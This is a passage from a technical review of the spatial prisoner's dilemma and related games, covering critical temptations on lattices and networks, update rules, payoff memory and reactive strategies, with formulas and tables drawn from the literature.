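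Counting neighbours along a straight edge shows why a cluster can afford it. Take eight neighbours and synchronous unconditional imitation, and suppose that games are long and that players inside the cluster nearly always cooperate with one another. Let f be the share of rounds in which a player at the edge cooperates with a defector. That player has five neighbours of its own kind and three defectors, while the defector opposite faces three members of the cluster and five other defectors. The cluster advances if

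5(R − P) > 3f(T − S)

With f = 1 and the payoffs of the weak dilemma, this gives the familiar limit of b = 5/3. A strategy that withholds cooperation from defectors lowers f, which raises the limit.

| Strategy at the edge | Share of rounds exploited, f | Limit on b, weak dilemma | Limit on b, normalised donation game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| Reactive, forgives two in three | 2/3 | 2.5 | 1.75 |
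| Win-stay lose-shift | 1/2 | 3.33 | 2.17 |
| Reactive, forgives one in three | 1/3 | 5 | 3 |
| Tit-for-tat | close to 0 | none | none |

For the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the condition becomes f < 2/3, which matches the rate of forgiveness that did best on the lattice. Players can be as forgiving as conditions at the edge of the cluster allow, which lets them recover quickly from mistakes everywhere inside it.

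Win-stay lose-shift does not always succeed on lattices, however. Fort and Sicardi (2006), in *Evolutionary Markovian Strategies in 2 x 2 Spatial Games*, set all 16 deterministic memory-one strategies against one another. In a prisoner's dilemma with T = 1.333, P = 0.5 and four neighbours per player, several strategies coexisted when there was no noise. As the noise grew, only two were left, neither of them win-stay lose-shift, and they did not coexist. One was tit-for-tat, and the other cooperates only after it has defected against a cooperator.

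### A later check on mistakes

Champagne-Ruel and Charbonneau (2022), in *A Mutation Threshold for Cooperative Takeover*, returned to these questions through research on the origin of life, where some theories start from networks of cooperating molecules. They used a lattice of 128 by 128 players and three main strategies: always cooperate, always defect and tit-for-tat. Each player played 2,000 rounds with each of its eight neighbours, again with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and then everyone copied the highest scorer nearby. Each simulation lasted 500 such generations.

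Without mistakes, defectors spread briefly, then tit-for-tat took most of the lattice within a few tens of generations. When about one move in a million went wrong, tit-for-tat still eliminated most defectors, but unconditional cooperators ended up in the majority. Each player plays eight games of 2,000 rounds per generation, so even this error rate affects about three tit-for-tat players in a hundred each generation. Those players then earn less than unconditional cooperators who have only cooperative neighbours. This agrees with Lindgren and Nordahl's earlier findings. When nearly half of all moves went wrong, defectors took over.

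After a single mistake, two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting, and only a further mistake can bring mutual defection. While taking turns, they average 2.5 points per round, compared with 3 for mutual cooperation. Champagne-Ruel and Charbonneau instead describe the single mistake as the start of lasting mutual defection, which would also lower the pair's scores.

At an error rate of around 3 percent, clusters of unconditional cooperators survived, surrounded by defectors. These clusters are the frozen blocks of the memoryless model. The cooperator at the centre of a block earns 24 per round here, more than the 20 earned by the best-placed defector outside.

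The threshold in the paper's title concerns mutations in the error rate, not in the strategy. In one set of simulations, a player who copied a neighbour also copied that neighbour's error rate, which occasionally changed slightly. Tit-for-tat players who made fewer mistakes earned more, so their error rate fell over the generations, while that of the other strategies hardly changed. When the initial error rate was about one in 10,000, tit-for-tat took over the whole lattice at mutation probabilities from roughly 0.01 to about 0.8. It did not take over when players interacted with randomly chosen partners instead of neighbours.

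The paper measures tit-for-tat's share of the sites, although it calls this result a takeover by cooperation, and a lattice full of unconditional cooperators would be just as cooperative. The finding is better read as evidence that selection on a lattice can make reciprocators accurate, which removes tit-for-tat's main handicap.

### One temptation or many

Nakamaru and colleagues varied the length of the game, and Champagne-Ruel and Charbonneau varied the mistakes, but both kept the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 in all their simulations. Subtracting 1 from each payoff and halving the result gives a temptation of T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and a sucker's payoff of S = −0.5, which is halfway between those of the weak dilemma and the normalised donation game.

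That is already a high temptation for players with fixed moves, whose cooperation collapses near 5/3 even in the weak dilemma, where the sucker's payoff is milder. These studies therefore show that memory can sustain cooperation at one temptation where players without memory mostly fail to cooperate, but not how cooperation changes as the temptation rises. Brauchli and colleagues also addressed a different question, comparing a lattice with a mixed population. Others did vary the payoffs. Lindgren and Nordahl changed two of them to map where fixed cooperators and defectors coexist, Lindgren later tried different payoff matrices in repeated games, and Kirchkamp ran his automata over a space of games.

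In the normalised donation game, the ratio (T − S)/(R − P) in the formula for the ring equals 2b − 1, so tit-for-tat without mistakes spreads if games last more than 3 rounds on average at b = 2, and more than 39 at b = 20. A well-mixed population of tit-for-tat players can resist defectors with games of b rounds, or 2 and 20 rounds in these cases. Cooperation can still spread at a higher temptation if neighbours play more rounds before they change strategy, because the defector gains only once, while mutual cooperation is rewarded every round. In games of 2,000 rounds, as in the 2022 study, even a temptation of 20 would make little difference to tit-for-tat's border with defectors.

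The same extrapolation fails for win-stay lose-shift. Against a win-stay lose-shift player, a constant defector earns 5 and 1 in alternate rounds, an average of 3, which is also what two win-stay lose-shift players earn from each other. The standard payoffs are therefore at the point where the strategy stops being safe in a well-mixed population, and a longer game does not change this. Clusters raise the limit, but only to about 2.17 in the normalised donation game, according to the edge calculation. The strategy's success on lattices at a temptation of 2 is therefore weak evidence that it would succeed at 3, let alone at 20.

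## Noisy imitation and the narrow range for cooperation, 1998 to 2006

Between 1998 and 2006, physicists and mathematicians returned to players with fixed moves to try to find exactly where cooperation ends. On Nowak and May's lattice, the answer often depended on the starting state. In *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice*, Szabó and Tőke (1998) removed this dependence by combining noisy imitation with updating one player at a time.

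Szabó and Tőke used the weak dilemma with self-interaction and found two thresholds. With four neighbours and K = 0.5, cooperators took over the whole lattice when b was below 1.27 and died out when it was above 1.66. Between these values both strategies survived. Cooperators can take over at low temptation because a lone defector loses its advantage once it is copied. It earns more than anyone nearby, so a neighbour copies it, but the two then lower each other's incomes and one of them soon goes back to cooperating. The remaining defector may be one site away from where the first one started, so defectors wander across the lattice. When two of them meet, one often disappears.

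The upper threshold is the critical temptation, and it depends heavily on self-interaction. With self-interaction, Szabó and Tőke measured it at 1.85 for K = 0.1. Without it, a simulation by Szabó and Fáth at the same noise shows cooperators close to extinction at b = 1.036. At K = 0.4 they put the critical temptation at 1.073, so cooperation disappears once exploiting a cooperator yields about 7 percent more than cooperating with one. Cooperators take over the whole lattice only when b is below 0.952, where the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

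### How the last cooperators disappear

Just below the critical temptation, the remaining cooperators live in small colonies scattered among defectors. A colony drifts, grows, splits in two, merges with another or vanishes, and no new one can start where there are no cooperators to copy. An epidemic close to dying out behaves similarly. In the contact process, a simple lattice model of an epidemic, infected sites infect their neighbours at a certain rate and recover at a fixed rate. If the infection rate is too low, the disease disappears and cannot return.

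Physicists had found that many models of this kind approach extinction according to the same power laws, and they call the family the directed percolation universality class. In two dimensions, the share of cooperators ρ should follow

ρ ∝ (b_cr − b)^β, with β ≈ 0.58

where b_cr is the critical temptation. Szabó and Tőke measured exponents of 0.56 at K = 0.1 and 0.59 at K = 0.5, which agree with this value within statistical error.

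The law implies that cooperation declines continuously to zero, but ever more steeply. Each time the distance to the critical temptation halves, the lattice loses about a third of its remaining cooperators and takes about 2.5 times as long to settle. A simulation that stops too early will therefore count cooperators that would later have died out. Szabó and Fáth reported in their review that an accurate measurement at a cooperator share of 1 percent could take several weeks on a personal computer.

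The exponent is the same for very different lattices and noise levels, so it does not help predict the critical temptation. It also has little to do with the prisoner's dilemma in particular, because any strategy that spreads only between neighbours and cannot return once it has died out is likely to disappear in this way.

### Noise and the shape of the lattice

Szabó, Vukov and Szolnoki (2005), in *Phase diagrams for an evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma game on two-dimensional lattices*, measured the critical temptation over a wide range of noise, without self-interaction. On the square lattice with four neighbours, it peaks at a noise level of about K = 0.32 and falls to 1 as the noise approaches zero or becomes very large. At a temptation of b = 1.03, according to Szabó and Fáth, cooperators survive only if K is between 0.084 and 1.15. Moderate copying error therefore helps cooperation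 on this lattice. The sturdy clusters of 1992 do not reappear when the noise is removed, because players still copy a random neighbour who did better rather than the best one.

Each player also has four neighbours on the kagome lattice, a pattern of triangles that touch at their corners, but the result was different. The critical temptation there is 1.5 at zero noise and falls steadily as noise increases.

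Szabó and Fáth explain the difference by following a single triangle of cooperators among defectors. Each of the three cooperators earns 2 and belongs to a second triangle, whose other two members are defectors earning b each. One of these defectors soon copies the cooperator. The cooperator at the shared corner now earns 3, and the remaining defector, which touches two cooperators, earns 2b. If b is below 3/2, the remaining defector may also switch, completing a new triangle of cooperators. If it does not switch soon enough, the new cooperator, which earns only 1, goes back to defecting and the process can start again.

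Szabó and colleagues conjectured that cooperation can survive at vanishing noise only where overlapping triangles extend across the whole network. Their simulations on the triangular lattice and on the square lattice with eight neighbours agreed with this, as did the extinction of cooperators on the honeycomb and cubic lattices, which have no triangles. The conjecture excluded one-dimensional lattices, where triangles are not enough. On a ring where each player has two neighbours, cooperators die out at any temptation above 1, because a cooperator next to a defector earns at most 1 and that defector earns at least b. In Nakamaru and colleagues' model, however, tit-for-tat players could invade the same kind of ring if games lasted long enough.

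| Lattice, weak dilemma | Neighbours | Self-interaction | Noise K | Critical temptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 4 | yes | 0.1 | 1.85 |
| Square | 4 | yes | 0.5 | 1.66 |
| Square | 8 | yes | 0.02, 0.1 and 0.5 | below 1.4 |
| Square | 4 | no | 0.4 | 1.073 |
| Square | 4 | no | close to 0 | 1 |
| Kagome | 4 | no | close to 0 | 1.5 |
| Ring | 2 | no | any | 1 |

With eight neighbours and self-interaction, the limit in Nowak and May's deterministic model was 2.

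### The snowdrift game

These figures all come from the weak dilemma, which borders on the snowdrift game. In that game, two drivers are stuck on either side of a snowdrift. If at least one shovels, both get home, which is worth b to each. Shovelling takes effort c, which they share if both shovel. With the reward for mutual cooperation set to 1, the temptation is 1 + r and the sucker's payoff is 1 − r, where r = c/(2b − c). The best move is now the opposite of the other driver's, since shovelling alone is better than staying stuck.

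Cooperators therefore survive in a well-mixed population, where their share is 1 − r. Hauert and Doebeli found in 2004 that a lattice often reduces this share. Hauert (2007), in a chapter also titled *Evolutionary Dynamics*, gives figures for a square lattice of 100 by 100 players with four neighbours each. A player compares itself with one random neighbour and copies it only if it earned more, with a probability proportional to the difference. Cooperators did better than in a well-mixed population only when r was small. They died out above r = 0.68 (a temptation of 1.68), although 32 percent of a well-mixed population would still cooperate at that value.

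Under the same rule, cooperators in the normalised donation game survived up to a temptation of 1.076, so the benefit must be at least about 14 times the cost for them to survive. The lattice raises the highest temptation at which cooperators survive from 1 to about 1.08 in the prisoner's dilemma, and lowers it from 2 to about 1.68 in the snowdrift game.

Cooperators need compact clusters in the prisoner's dilemma, but in the snowdrift game they form thin, branching filaments because a player does best by differing from its neighbours. These filaments expose them to many defectors. Even a lone cooperator can survive for a while when r is below 0.6, because its payoff of 4(1 − r) is then higher than the 1 + r that each neighbouring defector earns.

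Hauert had already found in 2002 that space tends to favour the uncooperative strategy in games with these payoffs. On his tutorial site, EvoLudo, he reports that this also holds on triangular and hexagonal lattices, and with synchronous or asynchronous updating. The result depends more on how players compete. In his 2007 chapter, he adds that the harm to cooperation almost disappears under death-birth updating.

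### Networks with hubs

Lattices also give every player the same number of neighbours, unlike most social networks. In a scale-free network, most players have a few links, while a small number of players, called hubs, have very many. Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco reported in 2005 that cooperation stayed high on such networks at every temptation from 1 to 2 in the weak dilemma, even though players had only four links on average.

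Szabó and Fáth illustrate the mechanism with two connected hubs, one a cooperator and the other a defector, each with 49 other neighbours. Half of these neighbours cooperate at first. At b = 1.5 the defecting hub earns about 38 and the cooperating hub about 25, but both earn far more than the players around them, who therefore tend to copy their own hub. The defecting hub earns less as its neighbours start to defect, while the cooperating hub earns more as its neighbours start to cooperate. If every neighbour copied its hub, the cooperating hub would earn 49 and the defecting hub only 1.5, all of it from the cooperating hub. The defecting hub is then likely to copy the cooperating one. Without links between hubs, the high level of cooperation disappears.

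This mechanism relies on hubs earning more because they play more games. In *Does the scale-free topology favor the emergence of cooperation?*, Wu, Xu and Wang (2005) tested what happens without that advantage, using networks of 10,000 players. When they added up each player's payoffs, they found the same high cooperation as Santos and Pacheco. When they kept the copying rule but divided each player's income by its number of neighbours, cooperators became very rare above b = 1.4. With averaged payoffs and noisy imitation, cooperators died out above a critical temptation, as they do on the square lattice. Results on a random regular graph with four links per player were broadly similar, so Wu and colleagues saw no clear advantage in a scale-free network.

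Adding up payoffs makes sense if each new partner brings extra income, and averaging them makes sense if players divide a fixed amount of time among their partners. Even when payoffs are added up, hubs have an advantage only if maintaining links doesn't reduce a player's payoff. *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation*, a paper cited in *Invasion of cooperation in scale-free networks* (2014), states this in its title.

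Suppose that each player loses 0.5 in every game. On a lattice where each player has four neighbours, everyone loses 2, so the differences between players' payoffs stay the same. On a scale-free network, a cooperating hub with 50 neighbours, half of them cooperators, earns 25 but also loses 25. A defector with two links, one of them to the hub, earns 1.5 at b = 1.5 and loses only 1. The defector now has a higher payoff than the hub and no longer has a reason to copy the hub's strategy. The usual convention of setting the payoff for mutual defection to zero is therefore harmless on a lattice, but it can affect who imitates whom on a network with hubs.

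### The update rule and the number of neighbours

The result for scale-free networks holds under strong selection, as *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties* (2006) points out. Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, studied the opposite limit, weak selection. In the donation game under death-birth updating, they found that a lone cooperator's strategy has a better than 1/N chance of taking over a population of N players if

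b/c > k

where b is the benefit, c the cost and k the number of neighbours.

Ohtsuki and colleagues derived the rule with pair approximation, the method that Nakamaru and colleagues had applied to tit-for-tat. Let q_C|C be the probability that a cooperator's neighbour also cooperates, and q_C|D the probability that a defector's neighbour cooperates. Under weak selection, copying is almost random, so clusters reach their typical form long before the overall share of cooperators changes much.

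That typical form follows from counting links between cooperators. When a defector's site passes to a cooperator, the new cooperator is certain to have one cooperating neighbour, the one whose strategy it copied, and has (k − 1)q_C|D others on average. When a cooperator's site passes to a defector, the copied neighbour is a defector, so the change destroys (k − 1)q_C|C links between cooperators on average. Both changes are equally common when payoffs hardly matter. The number of links between cooperators is therefore steady when

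(k − 1)q_C|C = (k − 1)q_C|D + 1

In other words, among k − 1 of its neighbours, a cooperator has on average one more cooperator than a defector does.

When a player dies, a cooperator and a defector next to the empty site may compete to fill it. Both had the dead player as a neighbour, so any difference in the benefits they receive comes from their other k − 1 neighbours. The cooperator receives one more benefit b from these neighbours than the defector does, but loses c for each of its k neighbours. It has the advantage if b > kc.

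Under pairwise comparison, which includes noisy imitation, a player compares its income directly with a neighbour's. When a cooperator is compared with a defector, the cooperator still has one more cooperator among its other neighbours, but the defector has the cooperator as a neighbour. On average, both therefore have the same number of cooperating neighbours and receive the same benefits, so the cooperator is worse off by kc, however large the benefit is. In the weak dilemma, the defector earns b times as much as the cooperator for the same reason. Since very high noise amounts to weak selection, this explains why the critical temptation on the square lattice falls to 1 as K grows.

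Ohtsuki and colleagues also studied two other rules. Under birth-death updating, a player chosen for its high income replaces a random neighbour, and selection never favours cooperation, because cooperators again compete with the defectors they have helped. Under what they call imitation updating, a player's own strategy competes with those of all its neighbours, and selection favours cooperation when b/c > k + 2.

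If the reward for mutual cooperation is set to 1, the temptation in the donation game is b/(b − c), so the condition b/c > k means that the temptation is below k/(k − 1).

| Update rule, weak selection | Limit on temptation, 4 neighbours | Limit on temptation, 8 neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Death-birth | 1.33 | 1.14 |
| Imitation, own strategy included | 1.20 | 1.11 |
| Pairwise comparison | none above 1 | none above 1 |
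| Birth-death | none above 1 | none above 1 |

The limit of 1.33 is a lower standard than the critical temptations from simulations. The formula gives a lone cooperator a 1.05 percent chance of taking over a population of 100, compared with 1 percent by luck, when each individual has four neighbours, the benefit is 5, the cost is 1 and payoffs make up a thousandth of fitness. Selection favours cooperation by this standard, although defectors still win almost every time.

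Cooperation can also last without passing this test. Under the pairwise rule that Hauert used for the snowdrift game, a lone cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma always has less than a 1/N chance of taking over, but cooperators can coexist with defectors for an arbitrarily long time when the benefit is more than about 14 times the cost.

The rule b/c > k assumes a large population, weak selection and the same number of neighbours for everyone. It also assumes that the network has no loops, which is false on any lattice. Ohtsuki and colleagues tested the rule with a million simulated runs per setting, in populations of 100 or 500, and Hauert describes it as an excellent but slightly optimistic predictor. Pair approximation is much less reliable under strong selection. On the square lattice it predicts a critical temptation of 2 as noise approaches zero, while simulations give 1. Tracking blocks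 of nine sites instead of pairs gives 1.066 at K = 0.4, close to the measured 1.073, but requires far more equations.

### Exact results and their limits

Coalescent theory has since replaced pair approximation with exact results for weak selection. It traces two players' strategies back through the neighbours they were copied from until both lines reach a common source. Players whose lines met recently are likely to have the same strategy, so the average meeting times describe how strategies cluster on a given network, including the effects of its loops. According to the review by Wang and colleagues, this method now covers any population structure and any starting arrangement. Allen, Lippner and Nowak (2019), in *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs*, found especially simple conditions for networks where link strengths may differ but add up to the same total for every player, because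 the network's whole influence is then captured by its "effective degree".

The calculations grow quickly with the number of players, because the method needs a meeting time for every pair. Wang and colleagues report that the largest population analysed this way in the literature has about 5,000 players. They note that the calculations for about 1,000 players already exceed the memory of a laptop, which can easily simulate 160,000.

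Strong selection is a harder problem for the weak-selection theory than population size. Wang and colleagues show a lattice of 100 by 100 players under death-birth updating, in the weak dilemma with a temptation of 1.7. At a selection strength of 0.01, one strategy soon takes over, much as it would by chance, and the theory can predict each strategy's chance of doing so. At 0.1, cooperators and defectors coexist in a shifting pattern. The theory does not cover such patterns, so physicists still rely on simulation for the critical temptations they have measured on lattices since 1998.

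## Players who remember payoffs, from 2008

In the simulations behind these critical temptations, players compare only what they earned in the latest round. This favours a defector who has just broken into a cluster of cooperators, because its neighbours have not yet copied it. From 2008, several groups let players judge strategies by a longer record, though each player still made one fixed move towards all its neighbours. Alonso-Sanz, Martín and Martín had already studied memory in a spatial game in *The effect of memory in the spatial continuous-valued Prisoner's Dilemma* (2001), and Alonso-Sanz gave players a summary of their past winnings and moves in *Memory versus spatial disorder in the support of cooperation* (2009).

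### Remembered earnings on the square lattice

Qin, Chen and colleagues (2008), in *Effect of memory on the prisoner's dilemma game in a square lattice*, added memory to a model that Szabó and Tőke had already measured without it: the weak dilemma with four neighbours, self-interaction and K = 0.1. Each player keeps two running totals, M_C for what it earned while cooperating and M_D for what it earned while defecting. A cooperator who earns U in the current round has the score

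E = U + M_C

and noisy imitation compares this score, not U alone, with that of a random neighbour. After the round the totals change to

M_C → τ(M_C + U)

M_D → τM_D

where the memory factor τ lies between 0 and 1. For a defector, M_C and M_D swap roles. At τ = 0.5, last round's income counts for half and the income from the round before for a quarter.

Suppose b = 1.6 and τ = 0.5, and a single defector sits inside a large cluster of cooperators. One of its neighbours has just copied it. This new defector still has three cooperating neighbours, so it earns 3b, or 4.8, per round. Each of those three used to earn 5, including the point from self-play, and now earns 4. The table follows the new defector and one of the three, assuming nobody else changes strategy.

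| Round | New defector's income | New defector's score | Cooperator's income | Cooperator's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4 | 9 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 7.2 | 4 | 8.5 |
| 3 | 4.8 | 8.4 | 4 | 8.25 |
| Eventually | 4.8 | 9.6 | 4 | 8 |

Without memory, players compare 4.8 with 4 and defection spreads at once. With memory, the cooperator is ahead for two rounds. After each of these rounds, the new defector looks at a random neighbour, and it almost certainly returns to cooperation unless that neighbour is the original defector, a one in four chance. It therefore has about a 1 in 16 chance of still defecting in the third round. If it does, it has overtaken the cooperator, and from then on its remembered payoffs make it more likely to keep defecting.

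The same sums explain the lower of the model's two thresholds, below which cooperators take over the whole lattice. Two adjacent defectors earn 3b each and the cooperators beside them earn 4, so without memory the pair loses ground when b is below 4/3. If the pair has already defected for N earlier rounds, the condition becomes

b < 4 / [3(1 − τᴺ⁺¹)]

The published formula has another symbol in place of τ, apparently a misprint. Qin and colleagues estimated N from how long players kept a strategy in the simulations. With their estimates, the formula gives a threshold of about 1.65 at τ = 0.5, 1.76 at τ = 0.72 and 1.41 at τ = 0.9. The simulated threshold follows a similar curve and peaks near τ = 0.72.

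The threshold falls again at high τ because defectors also change strategy less often when memory is long. The number of rounds N for which players keep a strategy grows roughly as (1 − τ)^−2.22, while memory span grows only as 1/(1 − τ). At τ = 0.9, N is estimated at about 27 rounds, enough for a defector to build up nearly a full record. As N grows further, the threshold returns to 4/3, its value without memory. Between b = 1.75 and 1.8, raising τ above 0.72 reduced the share of cooperators.

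The upper threshold, the critical temptation above which cooperators die out, is about 1.85 without memory and rises steadily with τ. Part of the rise may come from reduced noise. Qin and colleagues add up remembered payoffs instead of averaging them, so at τ = 0.9 a player with a steady income has a score ten times that income, which has the same effect as dividing the noise K by ten. They wrote that noise makes no conspicuous difference to either threshold, but Szabó and Tőke had found a clearly higher critical temptation at lower noise on the same lattice.

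### Averages and delays

Danku, Perc and Szolnoki (2019), in *Knowing the past improves cooperation in the future*, avoided this problem by using a weighted average. Income from m rounds ago has weight α^m, and players ignore rounds whose weight is below 0.01. The latest round then makes up about half of the average at α = 0.5 and a tenth at α = 0.9. Each player on the lattice has four neighbours and does not play against itself, and K = 0.1. Under these conditions, cooperators without memory are close to extinction at b = 1.036. At b = 1.2, defectors took over the lattice when α was 0.5, and cooperators took over when it was 0.9.

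In this model the record belongs to the player, not the strategy, so a new defector's average still includes what it earned as a cooperator, and its one-round gain hardly shows. By the time the average has risen, some neighbours may have copied the defector, and its income has fallen. A new cooperator's average also lags behind its income, but this income grows as more neighbours start to cooperate. Memory therefore slows the spread of defection much more than the spread of cooperation, although the rule treats both strategies alike. Danku and colleagues confirmed this by counting how often recent and long-standing followers of each strategy replaced one another. Recent converts to cooperation formed a protective layer in front of the long-standing cooperators, and together they pushed back defectors who could earn only from other defectors.

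Cooperators could also win without averaging. In a second version, players usually replaced their latest income with a single older one. At b = 1.4, defectors took over when that income was one round old, but cooperators took over when it was three rounds old. With the three-round delay, cooperators also won from a compact disc at b = 1.3 and a sucker's payoff of −0.4, which is slightly harsher than the normalised donation game at the same temptation, where S is −0.3. A new defector's gain does no harm if nobody acts on it until it has passed. This explanation also fits Huberman and Glance's 1993 finding that cooperation recovers when players compare out-of-date scores.

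Very little memory may be enough in other settings too. Among the reciprocators in Glynatsi and colleagues' well-mixed population, cooperation was highest when players compared exact average payoffs, but it was nearly as high when they remembered only the last round with each of two partners.

### Reluctance to change strategy

Two other models slow down copying without storing any earnings. *Recorded punishment promotes cooperation in spatial prisoner's dilemma game* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2011) reduces the success of players who change strategy. Each time a player copies a neighbour, the model multiplies the weight of its income by 1 − α, where α is the punishment rate. The weight returns to 1 once the player has gone M rounds without copying anybody, where M is the memory length. With α = 0.1, a player who changes strategy twice in quick succession has only 81 percent of its income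 counted. The name "punishment" is misleading, because nobody retaliates against defectors and players who switch to cooperation receive the same penalty.

At b = 1.05 and K = 0.1, defectors took over when there was no penalty. With a penalty of α = 0.1 but no memory, cooperators survived in small clusters. With the same penalty and a memory of M = 5, cooperators declined at first and then took over the lattice. Longer memory helped them further, up to a point. Jin and colleagues also mapped the critical temptation across noise levels. The penalty raised it and memory raised it further, but cooperators still died out when temptation exceeded the new critical value.

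In *win-stay-lose-learn*, players consider copying only when they are dissatisfied. In *Win-stay-lose-learn promotes cooperation in the spatial prisoner's dilemma game*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2012) gave every player the same aspiration A per game, on a lattice where each player has four neighbours. A player whose income is at least 4A keeps its strategy, and anyone else uses noisy imitation. Without this rule, cooperators survived only below b = 1.05.

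| Aspiration A | Income needed | Cooperating neighbours a cooperator needs | Share of cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 47 percent at every b |
| 0.4 | 1.6 | 2 | about 70 percent up to b = 1.6 |
| 0.6 | 2.4 | 3 | nearly 100 percent up to b = 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 3.2 | 4 | none, even just above b = 1 |

When b passes the limits of 1.6 and 1.2, a defector becomes satisfied with fewer cooperating neighbours. At A = 0.6, a defector with two cooperating neighbours earns 2b. Below b = 1.2, this is less than the 2.4 it needs to be satisfied, so it keeps looking for something better, while a cooperator with three cooperating neighbours stays as it is. Above 1.2, both are satisfied. At A = 0.4, a defector with one cooperating neighbour becomes satisfied when b passes 1.6.

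At A = 0.2, cooperation no longer depends on temptation. Any player with at least one cooperating neighbour is satisfied, and when each player is equally likely to start as a cooperator or a defector, this is true of 15 players in 16. The lattice therefore barely changes, and the share of cooperators stays close to the initial 50 percent. The critical temptation disappears only because most players have stopped learning, including cooperators who keep cooperating while their neighbours exploit them.

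The rule compares current income with a fixed standard, so it involves memory only in that players hold on to their existing strategy. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Memory-based spatial evolutionary prisoner's dilemma*, explicitly define memory as resistance to changing one's own strategy, and also found more cooperation when this resistance was strong.

### Hubs and learners

Payoff memory has less consistent effects on networks other than the simple lattice. Lotfi and Rodrigues (2022), in *On the effect of memory on the Prisoner's Dilemma game*, simulated networks of 2,000 players with four links on average, and let players remember average payoffs over the last 1, 5 or 20 games. When players compared their own latest payoff with a neighbour's average, longer memory raised cooperation on both random and scale-free networks. When they compared their own average with a neighbour's, memory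 raised cooperation on scale-free networks only above b = 1.5. The second comparison is the fairer test because players judge themselves and their neighbours by the same standard. Hubs already support a good deal of cooperation at lower temptations, so memory can add less.

Lotfi and Rodrigues also rewired the networks so that hubs linked mainly to other hubs, or mainly to players with few links. Without memory, this clearly affected cooperation on scale-free networks. Longer memory reduced the effect. Cooperation was highest on scale-free networks with neither linking pattern when players remembered 20 games.

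*A memory-based spatial evolutionary game* (Pi, Feng and Deng, 2024) studies a snowdrift game with two types of player. "Profiteers" use noisy imitation, while "learners" do not copy and instead use Q-learning, which estimates from experience how much each move is worth given the number of cooperating neighbours. Players switch between the two types at random. Both types judge success by a sum of payoffs over the last M rounds, in which older rounds count for less. Because this is a snowdrift game, its temptation of 1 + r is not comparable with b in the weak dilemma.

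Memory had a large effect when every player was a profiteer. With r = 0.3, a memory of ten rounds and slow forgetting, cooperators took over the whole lattice, whereas 70 percent of a well-mixed population would cooperate. With r = 0.5, cooperators were a minority when players forgot quickly and a majority when they forgot slowly. When half the players were learners, longer memory and slower forgetting both reduced cooperation at r = 0.3, probably because Q-learning credits the whole remembered sum to the latest move. If each earlier round counts for 90 percent of the one after it, the latest of ten rounds makes up only about 15 percent of the weight. A long record that helps players compare strategies can therefore make it harder for learners to tell which of their own moves earned the payoff.

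### Defectors with a good record

Payoff memory shifts the critical temptation but doesn't remove it, except where players nearly stop changing strategy. It protects cooperators from defectors only if the defectors' success is brief. On a straight border between the two, with four neighbours and no self-interaction, a cooperator earns 3 in the weak dilemma and the defector opposite earns b. Above b = 3 the defector earns more in every round, and so also on average over any number of rounds. In the normalised donation game the cooperator earns only 4 − b, so the defector earns more above b = 2. Cooperators do best on straight borders, which suggests that no amount of payoff memory would save them far beyond these values. Danku and colleagues varied the temptation only up to 2, so their simulations of the weak dilemma do not reach b = 3.

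Javarone (2015), in *Statistical Physics of the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma with Memory-Aware Agents*, considered players who remember all their payoffs. A wall separates a group of cooperators from a mixed group, and each player plays with everyone on their own side. The mixed group turns to defection and then earns nothing more, while the cooperators' total payoffs grow every round. If a single cooperator crosses the wall late, its total is higher than any defector's, and the defectors copy it. If several defectors cross early, before the cooperators have accumulated much, the cooperators copy them. If nobody moves, defection wins in the mixed group despite perfect memory.

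The outcome therefore depends on which players have had time to build up a record, and cooperators do not always have that advantage. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Memory does not necessarily promote cooperation in dilemma games*, compared games with and without memory on lattices and in well-mixed populations and concluded that no general prediction is possible.

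## Players who remember what each neighbour did, 2011 to 2014

Payoff memory fails at high temptation because a defector who keeps earning well also has a good record of past payoffs. Players who remember moves can stop a defector from earning anything. Vukov and colleagues tested this on the square lattice in 2011, combining reactive strategies with the noisy imitation rule under which unconditional cooperators survive only in a narrow range of temptation. Kirchkamp's automata had already treated each neighbour separately in the 1990s, but Vukov and colleagues added a curve showing how cooperation changes as the temptation rises.

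### Reactive strategies in place of fixed moves

The players occupy a 100 by 100 lattice, each with four neighbours, and play the donation game with b − c = 1. Each player starts with a random p and q. It cooperates with probability (p + q)/2 in the first round, when it has nothing to react to, and then decides separately for each neighbour based on what that neighbour last did to it. At each step of the simulation, two random neighbours compare incomes, and one may copy the other's p and q by noisy imitation, with K = 0.4 and a copying error of σ = 0.005. Evolution could still have produced players that always cooperate, (1, 1), or always defect, (0, 0).

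Cooperation among unconditional players at the same noise ends at about b = 1.07 in the weak dilemma, where exploited cooperators lose less than they do here. Among reactive players, cooperation remained dominant even at high temptation. The average p stayed close to 1 at almost every b, while the average q fell as b rose. Vukov and colleagues explain that at low b an occasional defection does the partner little harm, so quick forgiveness is an advantage. At higher b the cost c = b − 1 is also higher, and players who retaliate more often do better.

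### One defector among cooperators

The payoffs around a single defector show why the temptation matters so much less. A defector among unconditional cooperators earns b from each of its four neighbours. Each neighbour earns 1 from each of its three other partners and 1 − b from the defector, for a total of 4 − b.

If the neighbours are reciprocators, they still cooperate with the intruder in the first round, because they remember only cooperation. From the second round they defect against the intruder and keep cooperating with everybody else. The intruder then earns 0 and each neighbour earns 3.

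| Temptation b | Defector, before retaliation | Each neighbour, before | Defector, after retaliation | Each neighbour, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 4.4 | 2.9 | 0 | 3 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 2.5 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 20 | 80 | −16 | 0 | 3 |

After neighbours retaliate, the size of the temptation no longer affects a defector's payoff, because nobody cooperates with it. If a neighbour earns 3 units more than the defector, then at K = 0.4 the defector copies that neighbour with probability 0.9994 when it compares payoffs, while the neighbour copies the defector about once in 1,800 comparisons.

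This defence depends on partner-specific memory, which lets the neighbours punish the intruder without harming other cooperators.

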